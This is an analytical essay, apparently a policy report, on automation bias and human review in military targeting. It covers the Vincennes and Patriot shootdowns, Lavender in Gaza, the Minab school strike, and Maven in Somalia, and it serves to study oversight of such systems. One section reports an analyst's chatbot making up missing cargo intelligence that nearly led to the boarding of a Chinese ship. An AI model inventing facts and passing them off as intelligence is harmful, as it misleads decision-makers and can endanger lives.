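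The written justification must include a fact from outside the summary because students in the experiment copied phrases. Such a fact also gives the next day's reviewer something to check, unlike "matches known profile". There is no menu of ready-made reasons because such menus worked poorly, according to the hospital records. The cell would have to add the written reasons to the logs that the bills in Congress would require.

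The protocol is least effective against omission errors, because the unmarked image helps only with images the software has already nominated for some other reason. Someone would also have to search a sample of the images with no nominations.

In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations, the staff approved 952 and rejected 48. A reviewer with limited time will be tempted to read all 48 rejections and only a few dozen approvals. Analysts would soon learn that a rejection is far more likely to be reviewed, and the cell would have a rejection rule in practice, whatever its written procedure required. If the reviewer instead samples 5% of each, they will read about 48 approvals a day, of which three or four will be wrong on average, but only two or three rejections. The reviewer would then need about two weeks of rejections, some 34 cases, to judge them fairly and tell a commander whether the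 cell is turning down too many real targets.

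## Inquiries into the Aegis and Patriot shootdowns

Accident inquiries study trained crews using real weapons, which almost none of the experiments did. Investigators can reconstruct the sequence of events, sometimes to the second, and identify conditions that contributed to it. But they cannot show that a remedy would have prevented the accident, because they cannot repeat the events with a better screen or a better-trained crew. Inquiries also follow only failures, not cases in which a crew under the same pressure correctly held its fire, so they yield neither a catch rate nor a false override rate.

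### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing some 290 people. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, initially announced that the plane had been diving outside its usual air corridor. The ship's data tapes showed that the airliner had climbed steadily inside its corridor while transmitting a civilian code.

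Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The first of the two main errors he identified involved the ship's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which queries an aircraft's transponder. An operator selected the airliner's track but left the query aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds, because the setting did not follow the aircraft automatically. The equipment probably picked up a military plane on the ground, and the operator reported an F-14 fighter.

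In the last minute or so, a second operator repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the operator's own console showed it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed on the report without checking the console in front of them. Captain Will Rogers, who was concentrating on the gunboats, decided to fire when the plane was about ten miles away.

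"Automation bias" is a poor label for most of this, because the system displayed the altitude correctly and anyone relying on the display would have known that the plane was climbing. Algorithm aversion doesn't fit well either. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft, but Crowe, in endorsing Fogarty's findings, noted that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". On Crowe's account, the crew had no machine identification to reject. They had the plane's position, altitude and speed, and a civilian code that military aircraft can also transmit.

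The adviser trusted colleagues more than any machine, and told the inquiry, "I had no reason to doubt them." Navy medical officers suggested that the second operator's error was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of a threat unconsciously distorts new data to fit. The crew came closest to automation bias in relying on a military code that appeared only once. Even then, the equipment had probably received a genuine signal, which the operator attributed to the wrong plane.

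Having more people involved did not ensure more checking. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Crowe could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. Rogers had also moved the ship's best air-warfare officer to a seat beside the captain's and left an inexperienced officer coordinating air defence. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought in hindsight that this had removed a double check.

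Crowe and Crist read the same evidence but disagreed about whether the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", in which case a clearer altitude display might have saved the airliner. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one piece of information settled the decision. If he was right, the captain would probably have fired at any unidentified aircraft that approached during the gunfight and ignored warnings, and a better display would have changed little.

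Fogarty recommended considering an altitude readout on the large screens the captain watched and finding a way to make the IFF query follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted a study of combat stress and suggested exercises in which drones flew like airliners among simulated attackers. Crowe added that the screens should perhaps show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

### The Navy's displays and team training

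The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes how researchers first tested experienced officers on existing displays in simulated coastal missions. The officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, mixed up climbing and descending aircraft, and kept their first assessment of a threat despite new information. The tests therefore showed that the Vincennes crew's mistakes were not peculiar to one ship, which an inquiry into a single accident could not have established.

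The programme's prototype display was meant to support officers' decisions without automating them. An arrow showed whether an aircraft was climbing, level or descending. A side-on plot replayed its flight path and marked the range of its weapons and the ship's. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions it required, such as that the aircraft was armed. These resemble the defeaters that Jovchevski and colleagues proposed 30 years later.

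Eight expert teams, each built around a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, completed two scenarios with their usual displays and two with an earlier version of the prototype alongside them. With the prototype, they needed significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers attending to the prototype 66% of the time.

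This is better evidence for military use than an experiment on used-car prices, because the participants were officers doing their own job. But the main results do not include how often teams fired on harmless aircraft. Crews could have taken more defensive actions against real threats because they became quicker to act against everything. Morrison and colleagues also could not separate the effects of the individual panels, so nobody knows whether the list of contrary evidence helped or the altitude arrow produced most of the effect.

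The programme also developed team training. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (1999), Johnston, Paris and Smith estimated that all of its training methods together would take about 12½ hours. They chose 5½ hours of training: a computer course on decision skills, a half-hour workshop on teamwork, and practice in simulated battles. After each battle, the instructor could replay it and pause at critical moments so that the team could compare its decisions with what had really happened. The teams then learned to run these reviews themselves.

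According to Johnston and colleagues, earlier experiments had shown that the displays and the training each improved performance under stress. They planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither, and four teams had finished when they wrote. Five other teams had tried the displays without the training, but they planned no group with the training alone. A good result would therefore have supported the combination without showing how much the training contributed. They also struggled to get raters to agree on scores for team decisions, so those scores are less dependable than a count of wrong approvals.

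### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of how the Army came to trust its air defence system too much. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot and related systems for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, and operators have few ways to influence the steps before firing. The automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Firing by default was reasonable for Safeguard, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly.

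The Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step, so crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came home confident. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on the mode. The Army nevertheless reduced crews' training and experience. After the 2003 shootdowns, an investigator told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

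During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In March 2003, one battery's system misclassified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, and the battery shot it down, killing its two crew.

Commanders then put the launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which was supposed to give people a chance to check again before firing. The second shootdown happened under this safeguard. Radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With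 no real missile to intercept, its interceptor hit a Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

The standby rule was a kind of hard stop, but the order that lifted it sounded like routine preparation. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. A safer rule would have required an order that could only mean "fire". Still, the standby rule probably didn't cause the shootdown, since a ready launcher in automatic mode would presumably have fired at the false track without an order.

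Accounts differ on whether anyone approved a wrong recommendation. In Hawley's account, nobody intended to approve the shot at the F/A-18, so the immediate error was confusion about the mode. The over-trust came earlier, when the Army chose that mode and taught crews to rely on it. Kahn and colleagues describe a semi-automatic engagement that a person confirmed. On Hawley's account, this could only have been the Tornado shootdown, though Hawley implies that its battery was in automatic mode too. If a person did confirm that shot, it was plausibly a commission error, provided contrary evidence was available.

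Crews had little time to decide in any case. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep them vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An Army board of inquiry criticised the crews' training for its "rote drills", but it also decided that there had been enough evidence to abort the second interceptor in flight, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley called this hindsight bias and thought the reprimand unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

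### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defense secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Batteries had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. The board's task force also examined the two shootdowns and a third incident, in which an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. It said it often had too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls.

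The military IFF system, Mode IV, had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries also had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters. Finally, crews had learned to trust Patriot's software. But the software, displays and operating rules were better suited to a heavy missile attack than to this war, in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

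Even a very accurate system produces many false alarms when friendly flights far outnumber enemy missiles. If Patriot had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 sorties would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, and nearly a third of its missile alarms would have been wrong. Patriot actually shot down two friendly aircraft and engaged nine missiles. That is one error in 20,500 sorties, or two errors in 11 engagements. The second rate is far more useful to an operator deciding whether to trust an alarm.

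The first two shortfalls also limit what better training could have done. A sceptical operator needs other evidence to check the machine against, and a battery with unreliable IFF and poor links may have had none. If so, trusting the machine was not automation bias.

### Reforms and their effects

The Army and the Air Force adopted some of the recommended changes and added restrictions of their own.

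| Change | What happened | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|
| More human control over engagements (Defense Science Board) | The Army added oversight to the chain of engagement decisions | Similar errors still occurred in later operational tests |
| Training in judgment and difficult cases (Army board, Hawley) | Courses added incidents like those of 2003 and taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but grew little longer | The same tests, especially when events departed from the script |
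| Longer service in crew positions (Hawley) | Not done as of 2017 | None |
| Reliable IFF and better links between radars (Defense Science Board) | A successor to Mode IV was already in development in 2004 | No before-and-after figures |
| Air Force approval for every Patriot shot | Imposed after the second shootdown and still in force in 2017 | No more Patriot launches in that war, but no more missiles to shoot at either |

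The operational tests are the best evidence on the training reforms, and they are discouraging. According to Hawley, crews still made errors like those of 2003, particularly in situations they had not seen or specifically trained for. That fits Bahner's finding that rehearsing one kind of failure did little to prepare people for another. But Hawley gives no error rates, so the reforms may have reduced such errors without eliminating them.

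The Air Force's restriction was the surest way to prevent another mistaken shot, because it barred batteries from firing without permission, even in self-defence. It also made Patriot much less useful, since a ballistic missile may land before a battery gets permission.

### Comparing the Army and the Navy

Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, attribute the difference between Patriot and Aegis crews to how each service organised them. Both systems can track aircraft and missiles, identify threats and fire without further human action. The Army made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a tracked object, warned them that equipment could fail and made them responsible for the result. They conclude that the Army's choices favoured the machine's decisions and the Navy's favoured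 human ones.

The comparison doesn't show that the Navy's approach is safer. The Navy's one shootdown killed about 290 people and the Army's two killed three, but those totals mainly reflect the type of aircraft hit. A fair comparison would require knowing how many friendly aircraft each service's crews tracked, in which mode, and how many machine errors they caught. Kahn and colleagues do not give those figures and acknowledge that neither approach eliminates accidents.

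Aegis and Patriot also differ in design. An Aegis crew can separately switch on automatic IFF queries, automatic identification and the removal of false tracks, whereas Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. Some of the difference that Kahn and colleagues attribute to the organisations may therefore come from the design. The missions differed too. The Vincennes was dealing with an aircraft and gunboats, while Patriot crews were waiting for ballistic missiles that left far less time for human judgment.

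Another problem is that the Navy training manual Kahn and colleagues quote is from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner. Its scepticism about equipment may reflect lessons from that accident, so it is not evidence of how the Navy trained crews beforehand. A crew that distrusts its equipment can still shoot too readily, and the manual is not especially cautious about firing. It instructs sailors to "assume that the contact is an enemy" if time is short and the contact does not return the correct IFF response.

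Patriot's history supports the organisational explanation better. The Army first told crews to avoid automatic mode, then made it the default while cutting their training. But the Army also upgraded the missiles and software in those years, and in 2003 it sent Patriot into a war with tens of thousands of friendly sorties and an IFF system that often failed. Organisational choices probably contributed to the shootdowns, but the record does not show how much.

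## Reports on AI targeting in Gaza and the Iran war

The Pentagon published Fogarty's investigation of the Vincennes, so anyone can check what the crew's consoles displayed. Nothing comparable is public about AI targeting in Gaza or Iran. Most of the evidence comes from officers and officials who spoke to journalists, usually anonymously, and much of the coverage of Iran repeats the work of a few American newsrooms. These accounts describe real targeting staffs in wartime but include no measurements of how often those staffs caught the AI's errors.

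### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants, in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza told him that Lavender gave almost everyone in the territory a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people.

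About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, the army checked several hundred of the names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. It then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

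Confirming that a target was male could catch very few errors. The officers' examples of mistakes included police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled a militant's, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Most of them would have been men. If 5% of the people wrongly marked were women, the check would catch 5% of the errors. The army had measured an error rate of 10%, so 95 of every 1,000 names would still be wrongly approved. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant, so a wrong approval could kill a household with no militant in it.

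The army denied the central claims in a statement to the Guardian. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since the army was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did in practice, but they cannot both be right about whether Lavender scored people. Logs showing how long reviewers spent on each name and what they opened would settle much of the dispute.

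If the officers are right, over-trust was only part of the problem, because the army knew that about one name in ten was wrong and accepted this. A reviewer who approves a name in 20 seconds under such a policy may be well aware that the machine makes mistakes. The fault would then lie with the commanders under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the strike happened at around 10:45 a.m. The school was on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, on land that had once been part of their base.

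The fullest second-hand account of Bloomberg's investigation is *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. It describes two Tomahawk cruise missiles hitting the school and its grounds, while Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes three strikes. Video located by the investigative group Bellingcat showed a Tomahawk hitting the naval facility next to the school the same day, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks.

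Death counts also differ. Erfan cites Bloomberg's count of more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported at least 175 deaths in March, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported over 170, mostly students. Dataconomy, a technology site, reported at least 168.

The error began in an American database that listed the compound as a military site, although walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting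 the entry.

That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Outdated target data was a problem even before Maven. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of it was 10 or 20 years old.

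The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the Minab target was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the playground had been visible for at least a year, so even the old imagery may have contradicted the database. In that case, the problem was that nobody looked at it closely, or that nobody who did had the authority or time to change the entry.

### Target volume and staffing cuts

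The total number of targets struck rose from 1,000 on the first day to 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is an average of over 400 a day, less than half the first day's number. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, planners reportedly added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. It is not clear whether the school was among these or had stayed on an older list from when it belonged to the base.

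Target vetting, the military's procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, is optional. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the region, reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it also started the vetting procedure for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and recalled that by 2017 it was hard to find people to do it.

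The Pentagon had meanwhile cut much of the staff whose job was to look for civilians. A programme launched in 2022 called for mapping where civilians were before an attack and analysing the risks to them in depth. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration ended it in 2025. Centcom's team for reducing civilian harm went from ten people to one, according to both Allam and *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Fewer than 20 such staff remained across the department, and none of them reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

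A larger team might also have missed the error, since ten people could not have examined 1,000 targets closely in a day. But target lists are compiled over weeks, and the cuts removed the reviewers whose task differed most from the planners'. A specialist would have been looking for schools near military bases, while a planner would have been looking for naval buildings.

### Human error or over-reliance on AI

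In the first leaks from the inquiry, in March, officials told The New York Times that Centcom officers had produced the strike's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Futurism. Investigators were still asking whether AI had played a part, but the officials said the strike was "human error" either way. The New York Times (2026) also reported that people briefed on the inquiry did not yet know who had failed to verify the data.

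In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for software. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI was one of the causes, along with outdated intelligence and the staffing cuts. Staff had used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes, work that once took hours. Some Centcom personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on the Minab site, but it did not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

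These accounts are compatible. People let the database go out of date, and others may then have assumed that the software would detect this. If so, the staff made an omission error. They may also have been relying on a function that Maven did not have. Better training in what Maven checked could have corrected that belief, and this is the strongest argument for training in this episode.

The error counts as automation bias only if the reviewer had access to contrary evidence. The reviewer probably could not see the analyst's 2019 note, which was in an unconnected system, but could almost certainly have seen a satellite picture showing a playground, unless the workload left no time to open it. Distrust of AI would not have been enough to prevent the error, because a planner who ignored Maven completely but believed the official database would have chosen the same building.

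Reports also disagree about the role of language models. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently was not decisive in selecting the school. The military's records already listed the building as a type of target, so the mistake did not require false output from a model.

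Blaming human error protects a system that the Pentagon made a permanent programme in March, while blaming the software may spare the commanders who set the pace. O'Connor reports that former officials think AI systems largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the systems mainly served to generate as many high-value targets as possible. On that view, the staff used Maven for the purpose they had been given, which did not include checking.

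The inquiry could resolve some of this, but the Pentagon had not published the report by 22 September 2026. It was already overdue in July, when the Associated Press (2026) noted that more than 120 days had passed without a final accounting. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, came closest to an official acknowledgement when he testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

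Members of Congress have asked the right questions but have received no public answers. Common Dreams reports that in March, Democratic lawmakers asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. This was probably the hearing on military AI and human rights that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body, had announced. By then the bills discussed earlier were already before Congress. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and its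 protections for civilians.

### The changes to Maven

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven after Minab. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarises them. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts decide whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff have added more open-source (publicly available) intelligence about civilian activity near targets and tightened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

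Palantir says, in a description Erfan quotes, that the software can now find "inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a person is supposed to catch the machine's errors. The danger is that people will treat a target that passes the automated check as one that somebody has verified.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 target nominations are wrong, and reviewers working without an automated check catch 30 of them. With the check, they reject 90% of the wrong nominations it flags. They may still catch 30% of the wrong nominations it misses, or they may relax and catch only 5%.

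| Automated check | Reviewers' care with unflagged targets | Flagged and rejected | Unflagged but rejected | Caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | As before | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Flags 60 wrong targets | As before | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| Flags 60 wrong targets | Relaxed | 54 | 2 | 56 |
| Flags 20 wrong targets | Relaxed | 18 | 4 | 22 |

In the third row, the staff now over-trust the checker, but they still catch far more errors than before. In the last row, they would do better without it. With these figures, the checker has to flag about 29% of the wrong targets to make up for the staff's lost vigilance. A loss this large is plausible, since students in Skitka's simulator missed far more events when an aid that usually announced them stayed silent.

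False alarms also matter. If the check flags 60 of the 100 wrong nominations and a tenth of the 900 right ones, only 40% of its 150 flags will point to a real error. Reviewers who reject everything flagged will lose 90 valid targets. Those who get used to false alarms will start dismissing flags, as doctors do with drug warnings. A flag would be easier to judge if it came with its evidence, such as the image of the football pitch.

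The data a check uses matters as much as how often it raises an alert. A program that compares the target file with the database it came from will find that they agree. At Minab, both would have indicated a naval facility. In the used-car experiment, participants caught fewer errors when they were shown agreement, so a green mark based on such a comparison could be worse than no mark. Open-source data is the most promising of the changes because a public map or a school's web page comes from people who had no part in the original coding. But such data can also be wrong, or planted by an enemy who knows that labeling a barracks as a school will stop a strike.

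Stricter rules for updating target files depend least on people's attitudes. A ban on strikes based on imagery older than a set number of days would apply equally to trusting and sceptical reviewers, and a supervisor could check whether staff obeyed it. The Yeshiva World does not give a maximum age for imagery. Staff would also need to examine each new image afresh, because the seven-year-old picture of Minab may already have shown the playground.

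Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If the new check flags a school and an analyst removes it from that night's list, the entry may still read "naval facility" when another staff uses it the next year. Much the same thing happened to the analyst's note in 2019. More than 100,000 personnel now use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), so a correction that stays in one headquarters leaves many others exposed to the same error.

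Bloomberg's account, as relayed, includes no test results for the changes and no evidence of how reviewers behave when Maven raises no flag. The Pentagon could test both before another war. Examiners could mix 100 former military buildings that are now schools, clinics or flats with 900 valid targets, then have one group of staff review them with the new check and another without it. They would need to report results separately for the civilian buildings the check failed to flag, because those results would show whether reviewers trusted it too much.

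### The report about a Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly indicated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that CNN revealed this on 18 September 2026, citing four anonymous sources. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the ship's cargo, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

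*CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times (环球时报), reports that officers found the error when they rechecked the intelligence just before the operation and traced the claim to a chatbot. By then, armed troops were ready to board and aircraft were already involved. People familiar with the military's systems suspected that the chatbot was a repackaged commercial model that had mixed public and internal information and made up what was missing.

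The officers caught the false claim by asking where it came from. By then it had already got past the analyst and the staff who planned the operation. Rereading the report more carefully would probably not have been enough, because a false claim can be internally consistent. The planners may not have been over-trusting a machine, since they had what looked like a colleague's assessment, and normal intelligence reports don't mark which sentences a chatbot supplied. The sourcing requirement in the Senate committee's bill could help in a case like this.

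This case does not show that late human checks work in general. Boarding a Chinese ship could start a war, so senior officers had strong reason to look again, and they had only one ship to check. A building that is one of 1,000 targets in a day does not get that attention. Global Times did not report whether the recheck was routine or prompted by suspicion, which another headquarters would need to know to copy it. Reporters also hear about such errors mainly when someone catches them in time or when the results are too terrible to hide.

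### Early Maven in Somalia

Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven's image-recognition models reached the base used by US special forces there. The analysis appeared in November 2026 in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) and in The Intercept, an American investigative site, as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

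| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths reflects the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate per strike accounts for only about 19 of the 79 deaths. The rise in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance, since one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine. But the number of strikes is also relevant, because Maven's purpose was to find more targets faster, and a system can increase civilian deaths that way even if each strike is planned as carefully as before.

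But other changes at about the same time could each have produced more strikes and more deaths without AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars cannot compare AI-assisted strikes with others. The Intercept acknowledges that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible".

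A comparison with a country where the rules were loosened before Maven was in use would be more informative. If deaths per strike rose as much there, the new rules would be the more likely cause. Even if Maven clearly had an effect, that would not show that anyone trusted it too much, because analysts could check every label carefully and still strike more often under permissive rules. The figures do undermine the claim that AI had made targeting in Somalia safer, for which Shabibi found no evidence.

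The early models were also much less accurate than a present-day staff would expect. Bot Mutiny, citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that their accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions was below 30%, and at times below 10%. By 2024, Maven was about 60% accurate overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times. An analyst who saw most labels fail might well have distrusted the software, so results from Somalia do not necessarily apply to Iran. At Minab, the building existed but the records described it wrongly, so detection accuracy was not the issue.

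A 2019 incident in Syria illustrates the same distinction. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. One of the men in the vehicle, a farm labourer named Barakat, later told the American broadcaster NPR that the strike killed two of his friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected the vehicle and prevented an omission error, but the detection could not show who was inside, and a commander in the middle of a raid had little chance to find out.

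## What the remedies cost in speed and accountability

Nearly every measure against automation bias takes time that reviewers could otherwise spend finding out who is inside a vehicle or building. Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 target nominations a day and has 50 reviewers who each work 12 hours. Together they have 600 hours, or 36 minutes per target. If two people must review each target independently, each has 18 minutes. If each must also spend ten minutes writing a justification, each has eight minutes left to check the evidence.

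The table shows what happens if better software triples the number of nominations and the staff stays the same size.

| Rule | Checking time per reviewer, 1,000 targets | Checking time per reviewer, 3,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 36 minutes | 12 minutes |
| One reviewer, ten-minute justification | 26 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Two reviewers | 18 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Two reviewers, ten-minute justifications | 8 minutes | None: the writing alone takes 4 minutes more than each reviewer has |
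| Two reviewers, one-minute justifications | 17 minutes | 5 minutes |

With 3,000 nominations, ten-minute justifications alone would take 1,000 hours a day. The commander would need 150 reviewers to restore eight minutes of checking. Without them, the staff would probably keep signing and paste in reasons from earlier files. A one-minute justification is much more practical at this volume, and it may be enough, since Tao's students spent only about 22 extra seconds on each suggestion when they had to give reasons.

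The commander could also divide the time unequally. If 800 of the 1,000 targets are on known military sites and get ten minutes each, 140 minutes remain for each of the other 200. The danger is that the staff could put a target in the wrong group. The official database listed the school in Minab as a military site, so a staff that sorted by database entry would have given it the ten-minute review.

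### Speed and a cap on volume

The military case for speed rests mainly on the prospect of a much larger war. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the retired Air Force general David Deptula doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be much use against a competitor like China. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, describes American planners' fear that hesitation could become a strategic liability. Filler also argues on moral grounds that a commander who keeps a slower and less discriminating human process when a more precise AI tool is available accepts avoidable deaths in order to feel blameless.

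That argument is sound if the tool is more precise in the conditions where it is used. Article 36, a campaign group, replies that the pattern so far has been more attacks "with scant human evaluation". Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck 17,000 targets in Iran in 40 days, a pace Airwars called "near unprecedented in modern conflict". Nobody has shown how much of that pace was due to AI.

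"Speed" can mean striking one target sooner or striking more targets in a day. Delaying a strike on a mobile launcher can lead to deaths because the launcher may leave within 20 minutes, but a barracks will still be there the next day. A cap on nominations of planned targets such as barracks need not delay a strike on the launcher, and may even speed it up by leaving reviewers free.

A cap on nominations reduces the number of valid strikes. The invented system described earlier is right nine times in ten. With 1,000 nominations and careful reviewers, the staff approves 846 valid targets and 40 wrong ones. If the reviewers return to their old habits when given 3,000 nominations, catching 30% of the wrong ones and rejecting 2% of the valid ones, they approve 2,646 valid targets and 210 wrong ones. Lifting the cap then adds 1,800 valid strikes and 170 wrongful ones, or about one wrongful strike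 for every 11 valid ones. A commander might accept that ratio for air defence radars in open country, but it would be very hard to defend for buildings in a town. If the software ranks targets well, the extra targets are the least valuable on the list.

None of the Senate proposals that Just Security compares sets a limit on pace or states how much time a reviewer needs. The American military tends to resist such limits, but they have an advantage over most other remedies because a commander can enforce them without changing anyone's attitude to the software.

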